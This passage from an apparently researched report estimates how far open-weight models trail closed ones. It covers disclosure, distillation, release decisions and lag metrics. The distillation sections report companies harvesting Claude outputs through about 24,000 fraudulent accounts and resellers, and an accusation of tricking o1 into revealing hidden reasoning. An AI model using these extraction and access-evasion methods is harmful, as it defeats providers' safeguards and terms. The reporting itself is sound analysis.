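He then reduced the result to six months, partly because a former Google engineer had not found GPT-3 surprising and partly because interest in large language models was already growing. The estimate therefore relies heavily on judgement. It also covers discovery by any developer, open or closed. Open developers knew about GPT-3 from the day the paper came out, but still took 23 months to match it.

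### Does fuller disclosure shorten the lag?

If missing know-how were the main obstacle, open models should have matched the best-described systems fastest. The table starts with the systems whose developers described their methods fully or almost fully. AlphaFold 2 appears twice, once with the lag counted from DeepMind's paper and once from its earlier talk. For AlphaGo Zero, AlphaFold 3, IsoDDE and the AlphaFold 2 talk, the lag ends with an open model that came close to the original or was never shown to equal it.

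| System | Method | Code and weights | Training data | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, from the paper | Full paper | Weights and code to run them | Structures public, alignments withheld | 11 |
| GPT-2 | Paper, some settings missing | Smaller models | Outline | 6 |
| AlphaFold 3 | Full paper with pseudocode | None for six months | Structures public, predictions withheld | 6.5 |
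| GPT-3 | Full paper with settings | None | Outline | 23 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Full paper | None | None needed | 6.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Tuning procedure only | None | Almost nothing | 12 |
| AlphaFold 2, from the talk | Outline | None | Structures public | 6.5 |
| o1 | General approach | None | Nothing | 8.5 (4.3 by thresholds) |
| GPT-4 | Almost nothing | None | Nothing | 16 |
| IsoDDE | Nothing | None | Nothing | 5 |

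The median lag is 6.5 months for the five entries with a paper describing the whole method and 8.5 months for the other five. If we use the 4.3-month figure for o1, both medians are 6.5 months. We can't rule out a modest benefit from disclosure, because there are only ten entries and they use different standards for what counts as a match. Teams trying to match the more recent systems also had better software and more experience, which may have made up for the greater secrecy.

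Individual cases give better evidence. Cottier's best guesses imply that if OpenAI had published GPT-3's code and data, EleutherAI would have saved at most three months of the 20 between the GPT-3 paper and GPT-NeoX-20B, and Meta would have saved about two weeks on its training software. The missing information caused only a small part of either delay.

Attempts to match AlphaFold 2 show that the same information can help some groups much more than others. Two EleutherAI volunteers began to replicate it in early January 2021, a month after DeepMind's talk. By July, David Baker's group, which had worked on protein structure prediction for years, had published RoseTTAFold, while the volunteers' main effort was still unfinished. The volunteers may have been short of computing power as well as expertise.

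Baker's group, working from the outline, also fell short of AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI, reading the scores off a published chart, puts RoseTTAFold at about 80% and AlphaFold 2 at 90% on a measure of how well the predicted overall shape matches the real one. It also roughly estimates that RoseTTAFold used half as much training compute, so less compute, rather than missing know-how, may explain some of the gap.

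DeepSeek was in a better position than any of these groups when OpenAI announced o1. It had a head start in compute and its own reinforcement learning algorithm, and it could tell from OpenAI's announcement which direction would work. Several other companies released reasoning models within months. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the technique within about two weeks, though OpenAI had probably finished o1 well before announcing it.

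The teams trying to match GPT-3 knew most of the method but lacked the chips or, in Meta's case, started late. Secrecy is a more plausible cause of delay for GPT-4, because Meta had the money and staff but very little information about the model. Meta also chose when to begin its training run and how large to make it, so secrecy may not explain all 16 months of the delay.

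## Does training on a closed model's outputs shorten the lag?

Open developers used ChatGPT's answers to copy its style within four months of its launch, but took about a year to match it in blind votes. Newer evidence suggests that training on a stronger model's outputs can cut a follower's compute needs several-fold. Some US companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale, though outside researchers doubt that it explains much of their progress.

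### How one model learns from another's answers

A developer sends a closed model thousands of requests, saves the answers, and fine-tunes its own base model to predict them token by token. The developer doesn't need the closed model's weights or any knowledge of how they were made. People now call this distillation, but the word originally meant training a student model to learn the teacher's probability for every possible next token. After "The capital of Tanzania is", a teacher might give Dodoma 90% and Dar es Salaam 8%, and a student learns more from both numbers than from the single word "Dodoma". Companies don't show customers all these probabilities, so outsiders have to train on the text alone, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains.

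Developers can train on a closed model's outputs if the model is available as a public service, because a request for training data can look like any other request. Some developers send no requests and instead use conversations that users have posted online. OpenAI's terms forbid using its outputs to build competing models. But Nathan Lambert, who wrote the Interconnects article and works on the open OLMo models, notes that no company had acted against a small developer over this by early 2026.

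### Alpaca and Vicuna

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), announced by Stanford University on 13 March, showed how cheap the method could be. The team started with 175 requests and answers written by people. They showed some of these to text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, and had it write more in the same style, which gave them 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on eight A100s for three hours, which cost under $100.

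Five of Alpaca's developers compared its answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. By this test, a $600 project had matched a GPT-3.5 model three and a half months after ChatGPT's launch. But the test was small and used single requests, such as writing an email. Alpaca also seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it gave Tanzania's capital as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974.

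Vicuna followed on 30 March. The Vicuna Team (2023) fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on the website ShareGPT. Training cost about $300. The team had GPT-4 score each model's answers to 80 questions on a ten-point scale, and Vicuna's total was 638, which is 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The team rounded this to 90% of ChatGPT's quality in the announcement's title and called the test "fun and non-scientific" in a footnote.

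The percentage makes Vicuna look closer to ChatGPT than it was. Untuned LLaMA often fails to follow instructions, yet it scored 74% of Vicuna's total in GPT-4's comparison of the two. Vicuna's total also ranged from 638 to 704, depending on which model GPT-4 compared it with. The team found that GPT-4 was poor at judging mathematics and programming, and Vicuna was weak at both.

### Style without ability

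In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested whether models like these had really caught up. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and the two smallest LLaMAs (7 and 13 billion) on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations collected from public sources, mostly ShareGPT.

About 70 paid raters compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, again without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions (a test of factual knowledge), the imitators did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse, and training on more conversations didn't help.

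The raters seem to have rewarded style. The table compares answers from untuned LLaMA and an imitator with ChatGPT's answers to the same requests. The last column gives the results for a second set of ChatGPT answers, which are roughly the best results an imitator could achieve.

| Similarity to ChatGPT's answer | Untuned LLaMA | Imitator, 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
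| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

In one example, the researchers asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. The imitator laid out its answer just as ChatGPT did, with an overview, a list and a summary, but the content was completely wrong. A rater who didn't know the subject could easily have missed the errors. The researchers had left programming requests out of the human test because such raters could not judge them reliably.

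Imitating ChatGPT on a single task worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and fine-tuned the LLaMA models on those alone. ChatGPT scored 31 on Natural Questions.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Mixed ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT questions and answers in the test's style | 22 | 27 |

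The larger model closed 7 of the 11 points between itself and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues think that a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, which uses perhaps a thousand times as much text as fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to express that knowledge. Using a larger base model improved their results far more than adding conversations did. They therefore advised open developers to build better base models. They tried only simple fine-tuning, and acknowledged that using ChatGPT to guide reinforcement learning might work better.

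### R1's distilled models

Two years later, DeepSeek got much better results from the same basic method. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used R1 to write 800,000 examples and fine-tuned several smaller Qwen and Llama models on them, without reinforcement learning. In the table, AIME and MATH-500 test competition mathematics, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. All scores are percentages.

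| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion parameters | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
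| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Even the smallest distilled model beat GPT-4o at mathematics. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model scored 26 points higher on AIME than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. But small models learn some abilities much better than others. The smallest one reached 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 26% of its score on LiveCodeBench.

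The base models were better than in 2023, and the training set was much larger. Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 examples contain about 4 billion tokens, roughly 27 times the most that Gudibande and colleagues used. R1's examples also included its reasoning, so the students could learn the steps as well as the answers. The benchmarks mostly test reasoning, the skill the students were trained on, so the result fits the earlier finding that narrow imitation works. DeepSeek's experiments don't show how much each difference mattered.

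Guo and colleagues describe ordinary fine-tuning of the students on R1's text, and so does Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), although Epoch AI describes the students as learning from R1's full probabilities. A closed model's customers could also fine-tune on its text, provided they could get its reasoning. Anyone can see R1's reasoning, but OpenAI hid o1's.

### Did R1 itself learn from o1?

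Soon after R1's release, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking its service into revealing o1's hidden reasoning. Fortune (2025) suggested that o1's visible answers, which were also written step by step, might have been enough to help train a rival, and that OpenAI would find this hard to prove.

DeepSeek told referees for the journal *Nature* that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. But the company said its base model had been trained on web pages containing many answers from OpenAI's models, which may have helped indirectly.

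One of DeepSeek's experiments avoids this problem. The team used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from August 2024, the month before o1 appeared. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version its makers had tuned in the ordinary way. The original model could not have seen o1's reasoning, so reinforcement learning can produce much of the improvement without it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not completely rule out that R1 had learned from OpenAI's examples, but said that other groups' attempts to replicate it suggest DeepSeek didn't need them. Distillation from o1 is therefore possible but probably not the main reason DeepSeek caught up so quickly.

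### How much compute it could save

Epoch AI estimates from R1's distilled models that distillation cuts the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and a hundredfold or more on MATH. The saving varies too much between tests to show much about general ability, so Epoch AI also looked for broader evidence. OLMo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet voters preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on tests of factual recall. Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of tasks.

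Even a threefold saving would cut the lag by about half for a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget. By the earlier formula, where f is the factor by which cost falls each year, the wait would drop from ln 10 / ln f years to ln (10/3) / ln f. At f = 3.9, it falls from 20 months to 11, and at f = 13, from 11 months to 6. These figures may count some of the benefit twice, because estimates of f can already include gains from distillation. The follower also can't begin collecting answers until the leader's model is available.

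### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, safe replies to politically sensitive questions |
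| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, tool use |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and says the companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It published totals and descriptions but not the underlying records.

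Anthropic also argues that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic competes with all three and uses this argument to support export controls on chips, so the claim needs outside evidence.

Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. If each exchange had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the other two companies collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. That is at least seven times the 20 billion used to fine-tune OLMo 3, and Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model. But training on a strong model's answers sometimes makes another model worse, and working out how to use them is a research problem. Lambert doubts that distillation was crucial to these companies, or that anyone could easily measure its effect on the lag.

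In July Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, alleged that Moonshot had used Claude Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had made its progress independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Researchers pointed to a lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have affected Kimi K3 (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*).

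Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that in September US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, and OpenAI accused Moonshot. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation had contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

### What a follower still has to do itself

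Reinforcement learning limits how much a follower can copy, because the model has to learn from its own attempts. If a model tries a problem 16 times and every attempt fails, the attempts get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Copied examples can help a model reach its first successes. After that, most of the computing goes into generating the model's own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace.

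Beren (2026) argues on these grounds in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that Chinese companies would lose little if the US cut off their access. They could hire experts in China to write the starting examples, or have a model write many answers and keep the correct ones. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs because this is much cheaper than paying people. Lambert agrees that distillation matters less as developers do more reinforcement learning. It still helps a model start learning a new field, such as research-level physics, but the strongest model is often not the best one to train on.

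Followers also have other shortcuts. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) reports that leading US companies pay very high prices for new reinforcement learning tasks, which followers can later buy at a steep discount.

Leading companies can make copying harder by hiding a model's reasoning, and they could also keep their best models for themselves or for selected customers. Google stopped showing users Gemini's reasoning, probably to prevent copying. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to leading models would be only a temporary setback, worse for independent companies than for large ones such as ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data. Lambert doubts that any leading company will soon stop selling access to its models, because customers expect that access.

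### Which lags distillation can explain

Distillation didn't help anyone match GPT-2, GPT-3 or AlphaGo Zero. Meta and BigScience trained OPT-175B and BLOOM, their counterparts to GPT-3, on ordinary text. They had to reproduce a strong base model, and imitation does little to provide one. For AlphaFold 2, distillation saved the OpenFold team one training run, because they could label their extra proteins with DeepMind's published weights.

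ChatGPT's answers gave open developers a cheap substitute for the examples OpenAI had paid contractors to write. That substitute was available by March 2023, but open models matched GPT-3.5 in the Arena only after developers had released much better base models. Distillation can't have saved Meta much compute in matching GPT-4, since Meta probably used at least as much as OpenAI had.

Training on a closed model's outputs is more likely to have shortened the lags of 2025 and 2026, when followers had less compute than the leaders and the leaders' models could write out detailed reasoning and complete programming tasks. If the several-fold saving is real, it could shorten the lag by several months for a company with a tenth of the leader's budget.

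## How much did release decisions matter?

Training on a closed model's outputs can help other developers match it sooner, but the public gets an open model only if a developer who has built one releases it. Each lag is therefore the time until someone else can build an equal model, plus the time from then until someone who can do so releases one openly. For GPT-3, the first period lasted about 7 months and the second about 16.

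### Splitting GPT-3's 23 months

DeepMind had trained Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The first open model to match GPT-3, OPT-175B, came out in May 2022, and its weights were available only on request. In his study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier counts nine GPT-3-like models that other developers built in the meantime, none of which had widely accessible weights. The table lists the best-known closed models of the period.

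| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | 204 | May 2021 |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | 178 | August 2021 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Nvidia and Microsoft | 530 | October 2021 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | December 2021, a year after training |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 | March 2022 |
| PaLM | Google | 540 | April 2022 |

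Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town* points out that a model larger than GPT-3 isn't necessarily better. Huawei's PanGu-α had 200 billion parameters, but Cottier thinks it was worse than GPT-3 because Huawei hadn't trained it for long enough.

The split between 7 and 16 months is rough. DeepMind was apparently already working on Gopher's predecessors when the GPT-3 paper came out, so a team starting from the paper would probably have needed longer than seven months. Cottier also guesses, with low confidence, that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 seven months before publishing, which would put Gopher 14 months behind. And few companies had DeepMind's resources. If the first part ends instead with HyperCLOVA, the next GPT-3-like model to be announced, it lasts 12 months and the second part 11. Either way, at least 11 of the 23 months passed after a company other than OpenAI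 was able to build an open match.

### Would anyone have released a match sooner?

The companies in the table had reasons not to release their models. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind withheld the model to limit the spread of things that could cause harm. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, called ethical concerns "the single most important reason" for Google's secrecy and said that managers were genuinely worried about misuse. AI21 Labs sold access to its models, so publishing the weights would have undercut its business.

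Google was less consistent than DeepMind in its release decisions. It had published the weights of two language models, the 11-billion-parameter T5 in 2019 and Switch Transformer in 2021. It might have published PaLM's too, but PaLM came out only a month before OPT-175B, so this would hardly have shortened the time open models took to match GPT-3.

Meta could more realistically have started earlier, though there is no sign that it considered this. Cottier's estimates suggest that a year is more than enough for a capable company to build a GPT-3-like model. If Meta had begun in mid-2020 instead of late 2021, it could probably have released one by mid-2021, cutting the lag by almost a year.

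Release decisions mattered much less for AlphaFold 2. Uni-Fold was still closed when its developers reported matching AlphaFold 2 in April 2022, but OpenFold, an open model, followed in June. So for at most two of the 19 months that open models took to catch up, a model known to match AlphaFold 2 existed but was closed.

### What the leader can do to slow others

A company can delay announcing a model. Cottier thinks the delays of about four months to the GPT-3 paper and nine months to the Gopher paper significantly slowed the spread of similar models, though he didn't estimate by how much. The evidence is better for GPT-3, which Irving said "did add an organizational push" for DeepMind to train larger language models. An earlier paper would presumably have given DeepMind that push earlier.

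Meta started building OPT-175B about two months before the Gopher paper appeared, so that paper can't have prompted the project. An earlier paper might have, but nobody knows whether one did.

Measuring the lag from the paper's publication leaves out any delay between finishing the model and publishing. That delay can even shorten the measured lag, because chips and public software keep improving before the leader publishes. If a rival would match the model in January 2022 regardless of the publication date, the lag is 20 months if the leader publishes in May 2020 and 16 months if it publishes in September 2020.

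Offering a model only as a service keeps the weights private but can attract imitators. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper without the blog post that usually accompanied its major results, and for six weeks Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% to 2% of their later peak. Searches peaked in late July 2020, after people demonstrated the model on Twitter. Cottier ranks publicity first among the factors that helped others follow GPT-3, so the service may have shortened the lag even though OpenAI kept the weights private.

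The service also annoyed people who wanted the weights. When BigScience announced BLOOM, it complained that universities, nonprofits and small companies found such models hard to create, study or use, and said that the project aimed to "change this status quo". Meta gave a similar reason for OPT-175B. Both projects were therefore partly responses to OpenAI's decision, though no such response produced a match within the first 22 months.

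Cottier's estimates suggest that withholding training code delays a large company less than a smaller group (two weeks for Meta, compared with two months for EleutherAI). Other companies may also supply the missing software. Nvidia, which wants people to train models on its chips, published its Megatron-LM training code but kept the weights of its Megatron model. Releasing the weights would have let some potential customers avoid training their own models.

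A restrictive licence can also prompt developers to build a replacement, as AlphaFold 3's terms and withheld code did. Evidence that licences alone slow down determined developers is hard to find. Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that licences have not so far determined which models people adopt, and that many users ignore the terms. A large drug company with a legal department is less likely than a hobbyist to ignore them.

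A leading lab's release decisions can also influence other labs. When OpenAI staged its release of GPT-2, AI21 Labs had trained a similar model and followed the same schedule out of respect for OpenAI's researchers, even though it disagreed with them about the danger. Two students published a full-size copy of GPT-2 anyway. Voluntary restraint can postpone an open match only if every group able to build one agrees to wait.

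Publishing the weights ends the lag at once, but may do little to help rivals build better models. Cottier estimated that access to OPT-175B and BLOOM would bring forward progress in applying language models by about two weeks (zero to two months). He expected little effect on the training of new leading models, since such training depends more on chips and engineers than on an older model's weights.

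### Why followers publish their weights

Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language model projects. Some wanted to widen access to AI or promote open science, while others wanted to build up a regional industry or serve languages that other models neglect. BigScience, which had volunteers from 66 countries and no product to protect, combined several of these aims.

Meta's reasons were more commercial. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Llama would improve faster as more people used it. Epoch AI reports that in a July 2024 essay he also argued that open models protect users' privacy and are safer because more people can examine them. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so giving away a language model cost it few sales. A leaked Google memo shows that some of Meta's rivals took this strategy seriously. Its author argued that Google had "no moat"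 against open models and should also try to benefit from outsiders' work.

DeepMind had not given academic groups and drug companies a program they were free to retrain. They would all benefit from one, but few would want to pay for it alone, so the OpenFold Consortium had a practical reason to share.

Publishing a strong model also helps Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot attract users and investors. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that they need to be seen keeping up with the frontier to do so. Zhang's *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (2026) reports that Alibaba and MiniMax say they want to cut developers' costs and remove barriers to using AI. These motives are compatible, but the commercial one is more likely to change, because a company that opens its models to win customers may close them once it has enough customers to charge.

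### Changes of policy at Baidu, Meta and Alibaba

Baidu, the Chinese search company, had committed to closed models. Epoch AI reports that Baidu published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and cited DeepSeek as a reason. OpenAI, which had long kept its leading language models closed, released the gpt-oss models under a permissive licence in August 2025.

Meta moved the other way, toward closed models, and then partly back. After Llama 4's disappointing reception in 2025, it reportedly discussed abandoning the largest version, Behemoth, for a closed model. Its next family, Muse Spark, was closed at first, but by April 2026 Meta was saying it would eventually offer open versions. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September and would not say whether the weights would follow.

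On 15 October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a related model with 816 billion parameters. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says that people should be free to run advanced models wherever they like, including at home, and that open releases help safety research. The reversal that Chen (2026) describes in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* was only partial, because Meta had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, a few days earlier and kept it closed. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which would make it older than version 1.3.

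The licence also requires companies with total revenue of more than $20 million a month to get a separate agreement before using the model in a product. Some of its terms cover the model's outputs, so developers can't be sure that they may train other models on those outputs.

Alibaba has long published most of its Qwen models while keeping some of the largest, including Qwen3-Max, closed. In spring 2026 it also launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni without publishing their weights, although the previous Omni model had been open. An Alibaba Cloud spokesperson quoted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes technology news, explained that the Omni series was less popular with developers, judging by downloads. Shopifreaks' *Alibaba launches two closed-source AI models* (2026) attributes the change to competition with ByteDance and a wish to earn more from cloud customers. *Qwen3.7-Max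 Adds Speed and Power* also describes a shift towards keeping the best models closed and publishing less capable ones.

The shift was uneven. On 3 August Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model at the time, and promised to publish the weights the following week. Days later, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) reported that large commercial users of the next open Qwen model would have to pay Alibaba a share of their revenue from it. On 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max with closed weights. It promised to release smaller versions soon, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

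By late 2026, both companies kept their newest flagship models closed and openly released older or smaller ones. Each had also added commercial conditions to its open releases or reportedly planned to.

### How one company's decision changes the measured lag

The field's lag depends on the fastest developer that publishes its weights. Suppose three companies match a closed model after 4, 9 and 10 months. If all three publish, the lag is 4 months. If the first keeps its model closed, the lag rises to 9 months, even though all three companies are as capable as before. If the second also keeps its model closed, the lag rises only to 10 months. A single release decision therefore matters most when one open developer is far ahead of the others.

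We can roughly estimate the effect of release decisions from past cases if we assume that other developers would have acted the same way. Without OPT-175B, the next candidate to match GPT-3 would have been BLOOM, and the lag would have been 26 months instead of 23. Without Llama 3.1 405B, the lag for GPT-4 would have been at most 21 months instead of 16, because DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, also matched GPT-4. For GPT-3.5, keeping every Llama model closed might not have changed the 12-month lag, because Yi-34B and Mixtral had their own base models.

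These figures may understate Meta's influence because developers build on one another's releases. Tulu 2, for example, could not have matched GPT-3.5 without Llama 2's weights.

The effect of a release decision also depends on which models are compared. Lambert judged that Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the US company Reflection, had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models in a week. Without them, more than 20 Chinese models would have been ahead of the best Western ones. But Muse Spark Open still trailed two Chinese open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so Meta's decision to release it did not shorten the lag between closed models and the best open models worldwide.

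Alibaba's decision to close Qwen4-Max has a similarly mixed effect. The company says the model beat Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks, so publishing it would have moved open models forward on those tests. But *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba's own charts show Qwen4-Max at 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Kimi K3.1 at 67.2. Publishing Qwen4-Max would not have changed the best open score on that test.

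If several developers close their models at once, there may be no strong runner-up left. Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight companies to run short of funding first, possibly before the end of 2026, and their models to show the effects three to nine months later. In its view, a ban in one country would probably have less effect, because training a near-frontier model costs little compared with running it for many users. Another government could pay to train one and release it.

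In 2022 Cottier gave a 70% chance that, for the next five years, at least one developer would be able to match the best language models within a year and want to spread the results. The forecast has held up reasonably well since o1, though it was DeepSeek that matched o1, not Meta, which he had named as a candidate. He also thought it more likely than not that such releases would become much rarer after that, either because the leaders were too far ahead or because the remaining open developers had decided that publishing was too dangerous.

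## How far behind are open models now, and is the lag shrinking?

At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model on a general index of ability. The lag was longer during the year on tests with private questions and tests of hacking skill, mostly between four and ten months. All these lags are shorter than the 16 months open developers needed to match GPT-4, but whether the lag has shrunk since early 2025 depends on the test.

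### From scores to months

Most trackers use the same calculation. They give every model a score, find the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open one, and count the time between the two releases:

lag = open model's release date − date a closed model first reached its score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this to the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

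Both figures measure the age of the closed model that the best open model equals. The best closed model on 3 December was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368, and nobody can know how long open models will take to match it until one does. Three months is a reasonable reading of the past gap, but applying it to this model is a forecast, which will be too short if closed developers have just made an unusually large advance.

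Forward-looking averages are also too short for recent months because they leave out closed models that have no open match yet. For this reason, the LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks measures the lag backward.

Two backward-looking trackers can still disagree because they average differently. Suppose one closed model scores 32% in January, another scores 45% in June, and a new open model raises the best open score from 25% to 42% in September. Raschka's method gives a lag of three months. The LessWrong analysis measures the lag at each threshold the open model crossed, which is eight months at 30% and three months at 40%, for an average of five and a half months.

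Release-day lags also make open models look closer than they usually are. Raschka puts Kimi K3 at 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July, and K3.1 Pro followed about 100 days later. If no other open model overtook K3 in between, the lag grew from 95 days to 195, then fell to 64 when K3.1 Pro came out. The average lag between the two releases was about 145 days.

### General ability

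Epoch AI first estimated the lag in 2024, when it compared models one benchmark at a time and found that open models were 5 to 22 months behind. It later built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The first version of GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150.

In October 2025 Epoch AI plotted the best open and closed ECI scores since January 2023 and measured how many months later open models reached the same scores. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. Epoch AI counts a model as caught up if the difference in scores isn't statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for example, scored 125 and counts as a match for GPT-4 after about 14 months. The gap sometimes closed completely. Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

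In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since the start of the year. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and measured the time since the latest date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The average would have been six months if an open model had to score higher to count as having caught up. The rule makes this much difference because the scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 151.6, with a range of about 148 to 159.

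Epoch AI describes four months as slightly longer than its 2025 figure. This is weak evidence that the lag grew, because the method changed and four months is well inside the earlier interval.

Lags measured with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which most commentators quote, are a little shorter. In June 2026 *How far behind is open-source AI?* matched Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. Among the 23 models that had set a new record for open models, the lag ranged from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3.

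Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the lag by the length of task that a model completes half the time, using data from METR, an independent evaluator. It puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Mozilla estimates that the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so their lead lets them handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). It estimates that the task length for open models doubles faster, every 3.9 months, which would mean that they are catching up. But in November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that task lengths were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the leading models are improving at least as fast as the open models in Mozilla's analysis.

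### Private questions

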